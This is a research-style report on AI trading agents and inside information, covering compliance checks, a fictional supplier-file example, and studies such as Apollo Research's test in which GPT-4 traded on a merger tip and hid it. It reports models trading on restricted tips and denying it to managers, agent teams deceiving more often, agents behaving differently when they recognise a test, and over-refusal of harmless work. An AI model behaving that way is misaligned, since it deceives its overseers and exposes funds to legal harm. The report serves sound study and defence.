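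2. Grade the access. The agent's logs show whether it followed a link, guessed an address, disguised itself or used a login. This is also a look-up, but a lawyer must decide what the fund may do with anything the agent got by guessing an address or by more intrusive means.
3. Look for confidentiality or use terms in the document, on the website and in the fund's own contracts. Finding the words is a look-up, and interpreting them may need a lawyer.
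4. Look for signs of a leak, such as a payment to the source, an exact figure for an unreported quarter or a claim to work at the company. The agent can look up some of these facts, but whether they add up to a leak is a prediction.
5. Judge each doubtful item's own materiality. This is a prediction of what a jury would decide.
6. Ask whether the conclusion survives without the doubtful items. The agent can calculate this, but a lawyer must decide whether the result frees the fund to trade.

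The look-ups come first because most of them don't require reading the item. The agent can see a file's address, and often its sender and terms, before opening it. Judging how important the file is requires reading it, which may bar the fund from trading. A separate compliance model, with no connection to research or trading, should therefore open doubtful items.

If the first four checks raise no doubt, the fund can use the item no matter how important it is. If they do raise a doubt, a restriction on the item's use may still rule out trading, even if the item is unimportant. The agent should also escalate anything it got by bypassing a login, even if the contents are trivial, because bypassing the login may itself be a crime.

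An agent can fail the access check even with a valid login. According to the SEC's complaint, the Estonian firm's crawler retrieved password-protected material through a genuine client account. The agent's log therefore has to record what the account was for and which parts of the site the agent entered.

The operator may also not know what its agent did. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another organisation without human instruction. Hall asks what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. Until courts answer, an operator would be unwise to assume it is safe from liability because nobody told the agent to break in.

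The search for use terms has to cover companies that the document doesn't mention. Michael and colleagues point out that a confidentiality agreement for a deal may forbid using the information for *any* financial benefit, which would include trading a rival's shares. An agent that finds such a clause can flag it but should not try to settle exactly what it covers, since even judges have differed over the word "including" in Panuwat's case.

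To judge materiality, the agent should compare each doubtful item with what investors already know, not with its own notes. Suppose two leaked documents both show a company's sales rising 6 percent. If the agent updates its forecast after reading the first, the second will seem to add nothing, and the agent might wrongly clear it as immaterial. The agent should also assess fragments from the same source together, since a court may treat them as one fact.

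### A supplier's order file

Suppose analysts expect Marlow, a fictional maker of kitchen appliances, to report quarterly revenue of $1,000 million. An agent studies shop prices, public shipping records and licensed card data, and forecasts $1,020 million with a standard deviation of $25 million. It then changes the month in the web address of a motor supplier's brochure. No page links to the new address, but the server returns a spreadsheet of Marlow's orders, headed "customer confidential". Given how past orders have matched sales, the file implies revenue of $1,064 million, with a standard deviation of $8.5 million.

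The agent can combine the two estimates in the same way as a tip and public research, weighting each by the inverse of its variance (its squared standard deviation):

Weight on the file = (1 ÷ 8.5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 8.5² + 1 ÷ 25²) ≈ 0.896

Combined forecast = 0.104 × $1,020 million + 0.896 × $1,064 million ≈ $1,059 million

The combined standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 8.5² + 1 ÷ 25²), or about $8.0 million. One file that the agent was probably not meant to see therefore carries about 90 percent of the weight in the forecast, however many public sources the memo lists.

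The first three checks already justify stopping. The agent knows that the file belongs to the supplier, that it guessed the file's address and that the heading includes a request for confidentiality. There is little sign of a deliberate leak, since someone probably uploaded the spreadsheet by mistake.

The file is also very likely material. If the analysts' consensus is typically wrong by $25 million, an investor who knew only the consensus would raise her estimate to about $1,057 million after seeing the file. In Huang's case, the Third Circuit noted that revenue information will often satisfy the materiality test, and Huang conceded that knowing a company's total revenue in advance would have been material.

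Using only the clean sources, there is about a 79 percent chance that Marlow will beat the consensus, so the agent would still lean towards buying. But without the file, the expected surprise falls from $59 million to $20 million, and the agent is much less certain of it. If revenue were the only uncertainty, an investor who sizes bets by dividing the expected surprise by the variance would bet nearly 29 times as much with the file as without it. An agent that checked only whether its recommendation was still "buy" without the file would miss most of the file's effect.

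As with other documents found by guessing an address, it is unclear whether US law allows the fund to trade on the file, and EU law would probably forbid it. The agent should leave that decision to a compliance officer and a lawyer.

### What to report, withhold and escalate

The agent should stop work on Marlow and not try any more of the supplier's addresses. It should tell the compliance officer where the file is, how and when it found the address, the wording of the heading, which company the file concerns, and which people and agents have seen it. The officer may need to read the spreadsheet, but the alert doesn't need to include the sales forecast. The agent should put a sealed copy of the spreadsheet where only compliance staff can open it.

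The fund manager should not receive the file, the $1,064 million and $1,059 million figures, or any hint of their direction. Even an unusual refusal to discuss Marlow could suggest that the agent has found something. A routine message that the research is under review reveals less, if the fund also uses it for ordinary delays.

The agent's decision whether to release its clean forecast of $1,020 million can reveal what is in the file, even though the agent produced that figure before finding the file. Suppose the agent often makes forecasts like this one, later finds files like this one, and releases a forecast only when the file also points to revenue above the consensus. About 79 percent of all the forecasts would correctly predict that a company will beat the consensus, but about 96 percent of the *released* ones would. The manager could learn to trust the released forecasts more, although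 every source in each memo is public.

A fresh agent could safely make the forecast if it had no access to the file or to the first agent's later notes. It should use the sources the first agent chose before finding the file, and publish on a date fixed beforehand. The compliance officer should still approve the release, because anyone who knows about the file could influence the timing.

### Why deleting the file may not be enough

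Suppose the manager has read a memo forecasting $1,059 million, and the fund then deletes the file. She still remembers the forecast, so the SEC's awareness rule restricts her trading as much as it did before. The fund's own defence depends partly on its policies, which, according to the text of Rule 10b5-1 on eCFR, may stop trading in the affected shares or keep the information from the people who make decisions. Deleting the file after she has read the memo does neither, so it doesn't help that defence.

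An agent might not forget the file either. The file may have affected its notes, saved memory, summaries for other agents and later searches. The effect on its searches is the hardest to see. If the agent examined 20 public indicators after reading the file and kept the six that agreed with the file, a rerun on those six might produce $1,050 million without citing it. The fund would then wrongly treat the forecast as uncontaminated.

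If the fund has trained a model on the agent's notes, the model may retain traces of the file, and restoring a version saved before the exposure would be safest. *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models* (Anderson, 2026), an article about an SEC settlement with the trading firm Virtu, describes the problem of inside information within a model as "still largely untouched by doctrine".

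A rerun would count for more in courts that require proof that the trader used the information. Axelrod and Engelmyer report that the Eighth and Eleventh Circuits have required such proof even after the SEC adopted its awareness rule. They think more courts may do so now that the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. That may well happen, but a fund that trades nationally can't rely on being sued in a favourable court.

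Deletion can also harm the fund by removing evidence that the agent found the file by accident, or that the manager never opened it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime. The fund should block access to the file, keep the logs and let a lawyer decide what it may delete.

The restriction can be temporary. Once Marlow reports its revenue, the file's figures for that quarter will be largely worthless, but any orders it lists for the next quarter may still be secret. Michael and colleagues advise firms to record the date they receive restricted data, because old information is less likely to be material. An agent could also record when each figure is likely to become public.

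The fund may also complete a purchase it arranged before the agent found the file, if the arrangement meets the conditions of Rule 10b5-1. But any change to the amount, price or timing creates a new plan, and the fund would be adopting that plan while aware of the file.

### Can a fixed procedure apply a fact-specific standard?

Courts have repeatedly refused to reduce insider trading law to a checklist. In Huang's case, the Third Circuit called materiality a "fact-specific inquiry". It cited *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), in which the Supreme Court rejected a company's argument that reports of a drug's side effects were immaterial merely because they were not statistically significant. Courts are unlikely to accept a similar rule from an agent.

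This is a good objection to letting an agent decide that a doubtful item is immaterial. A fund could tell its agent to ignore anything likely to change expected revenue by less than 1 percent, but that figure would not bind a court, and a smaller change might matter a great deal to a company close to default. The agent's estimate can help a compliance officer decide which alerts to read first, but the fund should not rely on it to clear a borderline item.

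The objection is weaker against the checks on source, access and terms. An agent can check whether it guessed an address or found the word "confidential" without judging what a reasonable investor would think. The procedure only has to determine when the agent should stop and ask someone, not whether a trade is legal, so its rules can be stricter than the law. Investment firms already apply stricter rules when they ban all trading in a company on their restricted list, including trades that a court would allow. The drawback is extra alerts and some lost trades.

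Some relevant facts will never appear in an agent's logs. If the soccer player had copied figures from the laptop into an agent's notes, the agent would have seen only text from its user. Whether the player owed a duty could depend on his relationship with his partner, since SEC Rule 10b5-2 lists spouses but not unmarried partners, and on whether the two regularly shared confidences. The agent could not settle this by searching documents. It could still treat the unsourced figures as doubtful and ask where they came from, although the user might lie.

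Following the procedure honestly would not guarantee that the fund escapes liability. Panuwat asked the trial judge to instruct the jury on a "good faith defense", and the judge refused. But a fixed procedure helps more with US investment firms' separate duty to maintain policies against the misuse of inside information. Michael and colleagues explain that those policies must be reasonable, not perfect, and that this depends on whether the firm designed, tested and enforced controls suited to its business.

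## Apollo Research's trading agent and what models do with a tip

The checks for the Marlow file help only if the agent stops when it finds something it should not use. The best-known evidence on whether models do this comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In 2023 its researchers Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a chance to profit from a secret merger. They published the results as *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

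### A merger tip and a warning

GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a fictional firm and could look up shares, place trades and message colleagues. According to Manabat, the researchers first put the agent under three kinds of pressure. Its manager emailed that the company was doing badly and needed better results, the agent's search for promising low- and medium-risk trades failed, and a colleague forecast a general fall in the market. Another employee then told the agent about a merger that was still secret, and warned it that trading on the news was not allowed.

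In some runs, GPT-4 bought the shares, left the tip out of its report, and stuck to the false account when the manager asked whether it had known about the merger. Nobody had told it to break the rule or to lie. In its written reasoning, it usually recognised that the trade was unethical and illegal, then weighed the risks and justified going ahead. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that how often it traded depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from permissive to strongly discouraging.

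### Seven later models, alone and in teams

In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues ran Apollo's scenario on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models are versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek from 2024 and early 2025, so they are newer than GPT-4 but well behind the best models of late 2026. In the scenario, public research recommended holding the shares, while a private message revealed the coming merger.

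The researchers combined four sets of instructions, from "ethical" to "ruthless", with five kinds of pressure, and ran each model 100 times under every combination. They tested single agents and teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, one proposed a strategy, and one decided and reported to the manager. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 700 runs agreed with its judgement on all of them.

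| Condition | Single agent traded | Team traded | Single agent hid the reason | Team hid the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to survival | 41.5% | 95.6% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| High risk of discovery | 22.1% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Low risk of discovery | 45.4% | 67.5% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Strong earlier refusal | 33.1% | 59.7% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| Weak earlier refusal | 35.0% | 57.0% | 91.4% | 92.1% |
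| All conditions | 35.4% | 68.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The last two columns count only the runs in which the agent or team traded. A high risk of discovery halved trading by single agents, but those that traded anyway were just as likely to hide the reason. When the manager asked directly, 96.5 percent of the single agents and 99.8 percent of the teams that had hidden the reason kept hiding it. A fund that relied on these models to admit a bad trade would therefore have learned very little.

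Instructions made a large difference to single agents. Under the ethical instructions they traded, hid the reason and kept denying it in 7 percent of all runs, compared with 60 percent under the ruthless ones. For teams the figures were 37 and 83 percent. When the scenario also threatened survival, teams with ethical instructions deceived the manager to the end in 80 percent of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents did. (Training on general examples of honesty greatly reduced these rates.)

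The teams' results matter because a fund might well divide research among several agents in this way. A colleague's recommendation may have made the trade seem acceptable, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. This explanation is more likely than the tip losing its warning label when one agent summarised it for the next, because each agent in the sequential teams could read everything the earlier ones had written.

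### Was the scenario too contrived?

Apollo's researchers were looking for situations where a model would misbehave, so they gave it a failing firm, no good alternatives and a nearly certain profit. Manabat, who knew of no real case of insider trading by a misaligned AI, points out that even this design produced misconduct inconsistently. The percentages from such tests therefore poorly predict how often an agent at a real fund would trade on a tip.

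Shkolnikov objects on different grounds, that the prompt gave the model a role and a goal. A model continuing a story about a desperate trader may produce deception without any aim of its own to deceive. Because outputs are sampled randomly, a model can also give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability.

To separate these explanations, Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario for two recent open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with a script stating that the agent had already bought the shares. Shkolnikov measured the probability each model gave to admitting or denying that it had received secret information. When the manager did not know about the tip, compared with when she did, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. So the models' answers depended partly on whether a lie could still mislead her. But the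 size of the effect varied greatly with the wording, and for Gemma it was 59 points when "no" was the deceptive answer and 8 points when "yes" was.

Shkolnikov also found that telling the models how to conceal the tip had much more effect than giving them a motive to conceal it. Adding an instruction to describe the trade as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. This is good evidence that not every lie in such a test is a strategy the model devised itself.

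This objection matters for deciding whether models have hidden goals, but it hardly matters to a fund deciding whether to let one trade. A real trading agent also gets its role and profit target from a prompt, and if it trades on inside information, the fund faces the same investigation whether the goal came from the model or the prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the scenarios less artificial in *AM-Bench*, which tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 35 office scenarios, five of them in finance. They removed the urgent deadlines of earlier tests and let the agent discover both the threat and the chance to misbehave while doing routine tasks. Misconduct rates still differed by as much as 62 percentage points between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly did so.

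They hid the clues partly to make models less likely to recognise a test. It is unclear how often models recognise the insider trading scenario as a test, and a model that does might behave better than it would in real use. Shkolnikov told the models that the agent and its portfolio were fictional and that their own performance would be scored separately. The score then shifted their answers by about 6 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen, while the fictional gains shifted them by about 1 and 3. These results are tentative because the models did not reliably understand how the fictional gains worked.

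### Knowing, holding back and noticing

To handle inside information properly, an agent has to recognise a tip that someone has labelled as secret, refrain from using it, and notice when an unlabelled item is restricted. Apollo's scenario mainly tests whether the agent refrains, because the employee who passed on the tip also supplied the warning, and GPT-4's reasoning usually showed that it had understood.

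The warning also meant that GPT-4 didn't need to do any legal analysis, because it could obey the firm's rule. In Shkolnikov's version, the employee writes that the merger is not public and that management would not approve of trading on it, but she doesn't explain how she learned of it, which a US court would want to know under *Dirks*.

Obeying the firm will not always keep an agent from using the tip, because a dishonest fund manager might want it to. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) argues that earlier tests mostly measured whether agents would act against their company, and neglected cases where the company's interests conflict with the law. It tests agents in such cases and finds a gap in their training. An agent that held back in Apollo's scenario because management disapproved might use the tip if management approved.

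It is harder to test whether an agent notices inside information, because the tester can't label the information for it. Suppose the agent's notes on Marlow contain only the line "motor orders up 6 percent", which another agent copied from the supplier's confidential spreadsheet. An agent that obeys every warning would still use the line, since it carries no warning. Anyone monitoring the agent's reasoning would also find no sign that it knew it was doing something wrong.

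Zhang and colleagues offer a useful way to tell these failures apart. Their judge reads the agent's reasoning and checks whether the agent saw the threat, saw the chance to misbehave, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and explained its choice. They found that models sometimes did harm without showing that they fully understood the situation. More restraint would not help an agent that never noticed the problem. But none of their seven categories of misconduct, which include deception and sabotage, covers using restricted information in research.

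A model that refuses to manipulate a market when asked can still trade improperly while doing legitimate work. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design fake orders that would move a simulated market without triggering its surveillance rules. The model refused in all 240 rounds. When given the legitimate job of quoting prices to buyers and sellers, with no controls in place, it traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions, which can make a market look busier than it is. It could see its own open orders, but nobody had warned it about this risk. When the researchers added a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct, the number fell to 2 of 30.

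A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, rarely traded with itself even without the reminder. Adding the reminder had no detectable benefit and made the model complete fewer trades. The researchers had switched off both models' extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the mistakes. Their test concerned orders, not inside information, but it gives funds good reason not to assume that a model that refuses an obvious offence will also notice a less obvious one.

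### What the compliance tests measure

*FinSafetyBench*, by Hou, Jiang and colleagues, tests whether models refuse requests, in English and Chinese, that would break financial rules. It covers 14 kinds of crime and ethical violation and draws on real cases. The test is useful for checking whether a model would help a user who asks for something illegal. But a fund manager who asks for a sales forecast has made a proper request, and the problem arises only when the agent finds a file it shouldn't use.

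Legal knowledge is another part of the problem. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, drew on 1,389 official Chinese documents about insider trading. They gave models the facts of each case and compared the models' reasoning with steps identified by legal experts. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, matched about 72 percent of the steps. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95 out of 100 for coherence but matched only 66 percent, so an analysis can read well and still omit points that a legal decision needs. All these models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. But the models received case descriptions with the relevant facts already picked out, and an agent at work would have to find those facts itself.

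*ReguSim* (2026) tests trading agents and the models that monitor them for offences such as spoofing (placing orders and cancelling them to mislead others). In one example, two of four monitoring models wrongly flagged a trader whose small orders appeared among another trader's suspicious ones. Like *TradeGauntlet*, it assesses what an agent does in the market, not where the agent got its information.

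An agent that knows a secret is restricted must still work out which shares it affects. In *Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?*, Wilson, MacKay and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare companies' annual reports and find those most similar to the target in each of 30 takeovers. They then tested the hypothesis that the most similar companies' shares would react most to the news. The method ranked Incyte among Medivation's closest peers, as the SEC's case against Panuwat would suggest. Overall, the results were little better than chance, with 14 takeovers supporting the hypothesis, 12 contradicting it and 4 unclear.

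### Tests of whether an agent respects context

The closest tests come from research on privacy. They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the relevant facts as who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is and on what terms it is shared. Marlow can properly send its order figures to the supplier that makes its motors, but using the same figures in a fund's forecast breaks the terms on which Marlow shared them. An agent that could reason this way would be well prepared for US law, which also gives great weight to what the source of the information allowed.

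One such test, CI-Work, gives an agent essential and sensitive entries from a simulated company and requires it to pass on the essential ones and withhold the rest. *Capable but Careless* (2026) sets a similar task for agents that operate ordinary computer applications. Both are more realistic than asking a model whether a disclosure would be proper. That matters because a model's judgement and its behaviour can differ. Some of the work surveyed in *MPCI-Bench* (2026) examines this difference directly.

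But these tests score what the agent discloses, and an agent can keep a secret while trading on it. Panuwat's offence was buying options rather than disclosing Medivation's sale. *PrivacyFlow* describes an experiment called SPILLage, in which agents on live shopping sites revealed too much through clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text. This result suggests that actions deserve more attention, and a trade is an action that can depend on a secret without disclosing it.

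As of early December 2026, no published benchmark appears to test whether an agent notices that an unlabelled item is restricted and keeps it out of an investment conclusion. Such a benchmark could use pairs of research folders containing the same sales figure, taken from a licensed data vendor in one folder and from a customer's private order file in the other. The agent should use the vendor's figure and escalate the one from the order file. A model that judged only the figure's importance would fail because it would treat both folders alike.

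The benchmark would also need many harmless items, because an agent that escalates everything is useless. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 items are restricted, and an agent catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would raise 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones, and miss 5 restricted items. A scenario like Apollo's has a tip in every run, so it can't measure false alerts.

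Testers could check whether the agent used a restricted file by changing the number in it. Suppose Marlow's order file implies revenue of $1,064 million in half the runs and $976 million in the other half, with everything else unchanged. If the agent ignores the file, its average forecast should be about the same in both halves. If it gives the file the 90 percent weight calculated earlier, the averages will differ by about $79 million, even if every memo cites only public sources.

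## How the judgement could be trained

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published work on training an agent to keep restricted inputs out of investment research. Researchers have trained models on related problems, mostly in privacy, and their results suggest what a fund or an AI company should try and what might go wrong.

### The same figure from two sources

Most of the training set should be matched pairs of research folders, which would also make a good benchmark. In one folder, a data vendor reports that shoppers spent $25.2 million at a retailer on one bank's cards, and the vendor's licence allows trading on the data. In the other, an employee of the bank found the same total by searching its records, as Huang did.

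This is contextual integrity applied to research, since only the sender and the terms of sharing differ.

The pairs must not let the agent succeed just by checking whether material is marked "confidential". Vendors often mark their data this way to stop customers reselling it, and an employee's spreadsheet may contain inside information but carry no warning. The set should therefore include marked and unmarked examples of both inside information and other material.

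| Source of the $25.2 million | Marked "confidential"? | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, licensed for trading | No | Use |
| Vendor, licensed for trading | Yes, to prevent resale | Use |
| Bank employee's search | No | Escalate |
| Bank employee's search | Yes | Escalate |

An agent that escalated everything marked "confidential" would get two of the four right, no better than tossing a coin.

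*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar technique to train a model that detects breaches of Chinese financial rules in conversations with chatbots. A language model rewrote 55,920 improper questions as proper ones in nearly the same words. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". For an analyst agent, the pairs would need to differ in where the information came from instead of what the user intends.

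The companies and files should be fictional, since training on real leaked documents could put inside information into the model. *ReguSim* also uses synthetic records and invented rules. But models that write scenarios tend to repeat themselves. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found that all three of its scenario-writing models produced too many medical stories. A model asked for insider trading scenarios might write hundreds about secret mergers and few about supplier spreadsheets.

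Agents also need practice on long tasks, because they overlook things and their errors can build up. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), agents came across ready-made solutions to their coding tasks. On one set of tasks, when the agents did not use the solution, their reasoning failed to mention it more than 96 percent of the time. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes a study in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1 percent after one task to 9.6 percent after 40.

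Some training tasks should therefore hide one restricted document at a random position among perhaps 200 clean ones. In some of these tasks, the only trace of the document should be a line in another agent's summary. Most tasks should contain nothing restricted, so that the agent also learns to finish ordinary work.

### Labels from lawyers who disagree

Several lawyers should label each item, because some cases have no settled answer. Suppose five lawyers consider unpublished results that an agent found by guessing a web address, and three would forbid a US trade based on them. Recording only the majority view would make this case look as clear as one involving a stolen password. Discarding it would remove the kind of case the agent most needs to learn to escalate.

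The three financial experts in Dou and colleagues' study initially agreed on 86.9 percent of labels. After discussion, they dropped the 30 examples, out of 1,050, on which they still disagreed. Tamber and colleagues kept the disagreements in their privacy data, which contains 3,516 sets of labels and written reasons from 599 people. These people agreed about 78 percent of the time on whether a response leaked something sensitive. When AI judges were given the labels and reasons, their agreement with each other on leaks rose from 0.47 to 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

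Ordinary people's views help to define what counts as a breach of privacy, but lawyers can only predict what a court would decide about a trade. If three of five lawyers would forbid a trade, the agent shouldn't decide alone, but the split doesn't mean a court would find the trade illegal 60 percent of the time. The lawyers should also record which country's law they applied and when, since the same item can need different labels in New York and Frankfurt.

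### Why profit is a bad label

Automatic labels based on whether a trade made money or the share price later moved can't teach the agent which source to avoid, because both folders in a matched pair lead to the same trade and the same profit. These labels would be much cheaper, but they may even teach the agent to prefer restricted inputs, because a company's secret figures are usually more accurate than public estimates.

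A loss also doesn't show that an input was permissible to use. The SEC's figures imply that Huang lost nearly $3 million on some of his trades, although he used the same off-limits database for those as for the winning ones.

Later price moves are also a poor guide to materiality, which depends on what a reasonable investor would have thought at the time. Merger talks with a 60 percent chance of success may be material even if they fail and the price never rises. And a large move doesn't make a trade illegal, as the collapse of Equity Funding's shares in *Dirks* shows.

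### Fine-tuning on reasoned decisions

The simplest training method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce the answers in a set of examples. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on 6,348 cases under European and US privacy law and the EU's AI Act. They had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, reason about whether the law permitted the conduct in each case, prohibited it, or did not apply. A program checked the answers, and the researchers trained a much smaller model on 5,080 of these reasoned decisions. The smaller model's average accuracy on other cases rose from 79.7 to 87.4 percent, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 86.5 percent.

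They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. The model earned one point for a correct verdict and none for a wrong one. Accuracy rose only to 88.3 percent, and most of that gain came from one extra correct answer among about 43 health privacy cases. Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had to identify the sender, recipient or subject of the information, raising its score from 71.8 to 75.3 percent. That skill is closer to tracing a document's source, but an analyst agent would first have to find the facts that the model was given in these cases.

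*FinGuard* appears to be the only published training result on financial rules that is relevant to this problem. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 495,590 examples. Its F1 score on users' questions rose from 17 to 84 out of 100, compared with 74 for GPT-5.1 without this training. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

In a second stage, the model trained on questions it wrote itself. It wrote each question to be either proper or improper, then tried several times to classify it. A question scored highest when about half the classifications were right, which kept the practice difficult, and the F1 score rose to 90. A similar method could produce harder research folders, but only where the source makes the correct answer clear. If the model got the law wrong when writing a case, training would reinforce the error.

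*FinGuard* puts insider trading and market manipulation together in one of its 35 subcategories, so only about 29 of its 1,020 test examples concern either. The model also classifies the wording of a conversation and doesn't check whether a figure in a research folder came from a bank employee. Even the result on financial rules is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent would notice a restricted input.

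### Reasoning from a written policy

Deliberative alignment trains a model to apply written rules in its reasoning. As *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes it, a strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policies, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model, or a copy of the same one, then trains on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policies itself. The training set can be small; *STAR-1* (2025) uses about 1,000 examples, based on separate policies for eight kinds of harm.

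A fund could write its policy around the ordered checks on source, access and terms, then train the agent on worked examples of how to apply it. Drafting the policy would be useful in itself because it can reveal ambiguities. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes how OpenAI found ambiguities in a draft policy by having GPT-4 label content under it and explain where its labels differed from human ones. But researchers have used these methods for general safety, such as refusing to help with crimes, and apparently not for deciding which financial information an agent may use.

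### Rewarding the right use of information

Lan (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on about 700 synthetic tasks in which an assistant had some details it needed to share and others it should withhold. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation, gives the reward for each response:

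Reward = (needed details shared ÷ all needed details) − (restricted details shared ÷ all restricted details)

If a hotel booking needs four details and two others are restricted, an assistant that shares three of the needed details and one restricted detail scores 3/4 − 1/2 = 0.25. It scores 0 if it shares all six details or none.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the share of responses that withheld every restricted detail rose from 47 to 75 percent. The share that also included everything needed rose from 30 to 48 percent. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that the training also reduced leaks by about 17 to 19 percentage points on a separate benchmark for three of four models. The fourth, a version of Llama, did not improve.

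This reward only looks for words in the response. An agent could raise its forecast after reading Marlow's secret order file, leave the file out of its memo and receive a perfect score. *It Takes Two* (2026) proposes a more suitable goal, which is that restricted information should not change the model's output at all:

P(output | allowed information, restricted information, task) = P(output | allowed information, task)

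A fund could apply this to forecasts by running each training task with two versions of the order file and penalising any difference between the agent's forecasts. It should score escalation separately, because an agent that ignored the file would keep inside information out of its forecast but fail to tell the compliance officer what it had found.

Training directly on the equation made a model withhold more but complete its tasks less well. *It Takes Two* describes a method that worked better. The model first writes reasons for sharing or withholding each detail. One copy then receives the reasons for sharing, another receives the reasons for withholding, and training moves the model towards responses that both copies are likely to give. Qwen2.5-7B's share of fully correct responses rose from 23 to 53 percent, compared with 43 percent under Lan's method. When the researchers replaced the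 reasons with plain lists of allowed and forbidden details, a different model's score fell from 57 to 45 percent. This suggests that lawyers' reasons are worth collecting as well as their verdicts, although these experiments also concerned privacy rather than trading.

### What a miss costs

A trained agent still needs to know how suspicious an item must be before it escalates. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit, for the officer's time and the delay, and missing a restricted item costs 99. If *p* is the probability that an item is restricted, the agent should escalate when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher:

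99 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/100

The agent should therefore escalate anything with more than a 1 percent chance of being restricted.

Suppose 20 of every 10,000 items are restricted, and the agent catches 95 percent of them (its sensitivity) and passes 98 percent of the clean ones (its specificity).

- Restricted items flagged: 20 × 0.95 = 19
- Clean items flagged: 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Total flagged: about 219

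Only about 9 percent of the alerts are real, but that is well above the 1 percent threshold, so the officer should read them all. The total loss from the one miss and 200 false alarms is about 299 units, compared with 1,980 for ignoring every alert and 9,980 for escalating everything.

The result depends heavily on how rare restricted items are. If only one item in 10,000 were restricted, about 0.5 percent of the same agent's alerts would be correct, and they would not be worth reading at these costs.

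Matched pairs create a related problem, because half the folders in them are restricted. An agent trained only on such pairs may give far too high a probability in ordinary work, where 0.2 percent of items are restricted. If it learned the pairs perfectly, a score of 50 percent would correspond to a true probability of 0.2 percent, and a score of about 83 percent to the 1 percent threshold. *FinGuard* also trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and 73 percent of its test questions were unsafe, so its F1 score doesn't show how many false alarms a fund would get.

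The 99-to-1 ratio is an assumption, and a fund might reasonably choose a much higher one. If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.005 percent. Even items the agent has passed have about a 0.01 percent chance of being restricted, which is above that threshold, so the fund would have to escalate everything or build a better checker. In practice most misses would cost less, because many restricted items never influence a trade. The fund could use a low threshold for items that strongly affect a forecast and a higher one for the rest.

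### Refusing too much

Safety training often makes models reject harmless requests, a fault known as over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes benchmarks that measure it with harmless questions containing dangerous-looking words. An analyst agent with this fault might refuse to read a newspaper report about a leak, or a court judgment that quotes a confidential email.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models were more likely to reject harmless questions that resembled phrases that had triggered refusals in training. Training on harmless examples that resembled those phrases substantially reduced these refusals. This is further evidence for including licensed data marked "confidential" in the training set. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity as it runs. *AlphaAlign*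 (2025) reports reducing over-refusal with reinforcement learning that needs only a safe or unsafe label for each request. But these methods concern general safety, where the request itself is usually what is harmful or harmless, whereas a request for a sales forecast is proper whichever folder the agent opens to answer it.

Training a model to refuse can also be a mistake. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) gives an example from a Chinese finance benchmark where a brokerage employee asks whether they can get other institutions' unpublished research reports. The listed answer is a refusal. A more useful answer would explain whose permission the employee needs, since a research firm may lawfully share a report before publication.

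Training for privacy can have a similar effect. In one of Tamber and colleagues' experiments, training with a reward model built from people's preferences and leak labels cut a small model's leaks from 56 to 28 percent of responses. But the share of responses that left out something the task needed rose from 53 to 62 percent. A reward based on the full human labels and reasons for each task cut leaks almost as much without increasing omissions. The researchers also penalised very short responses, because a nearly empty message leaks nothing. An analyst agent's reward should similarly penalise the agent for failing to use clean findings.

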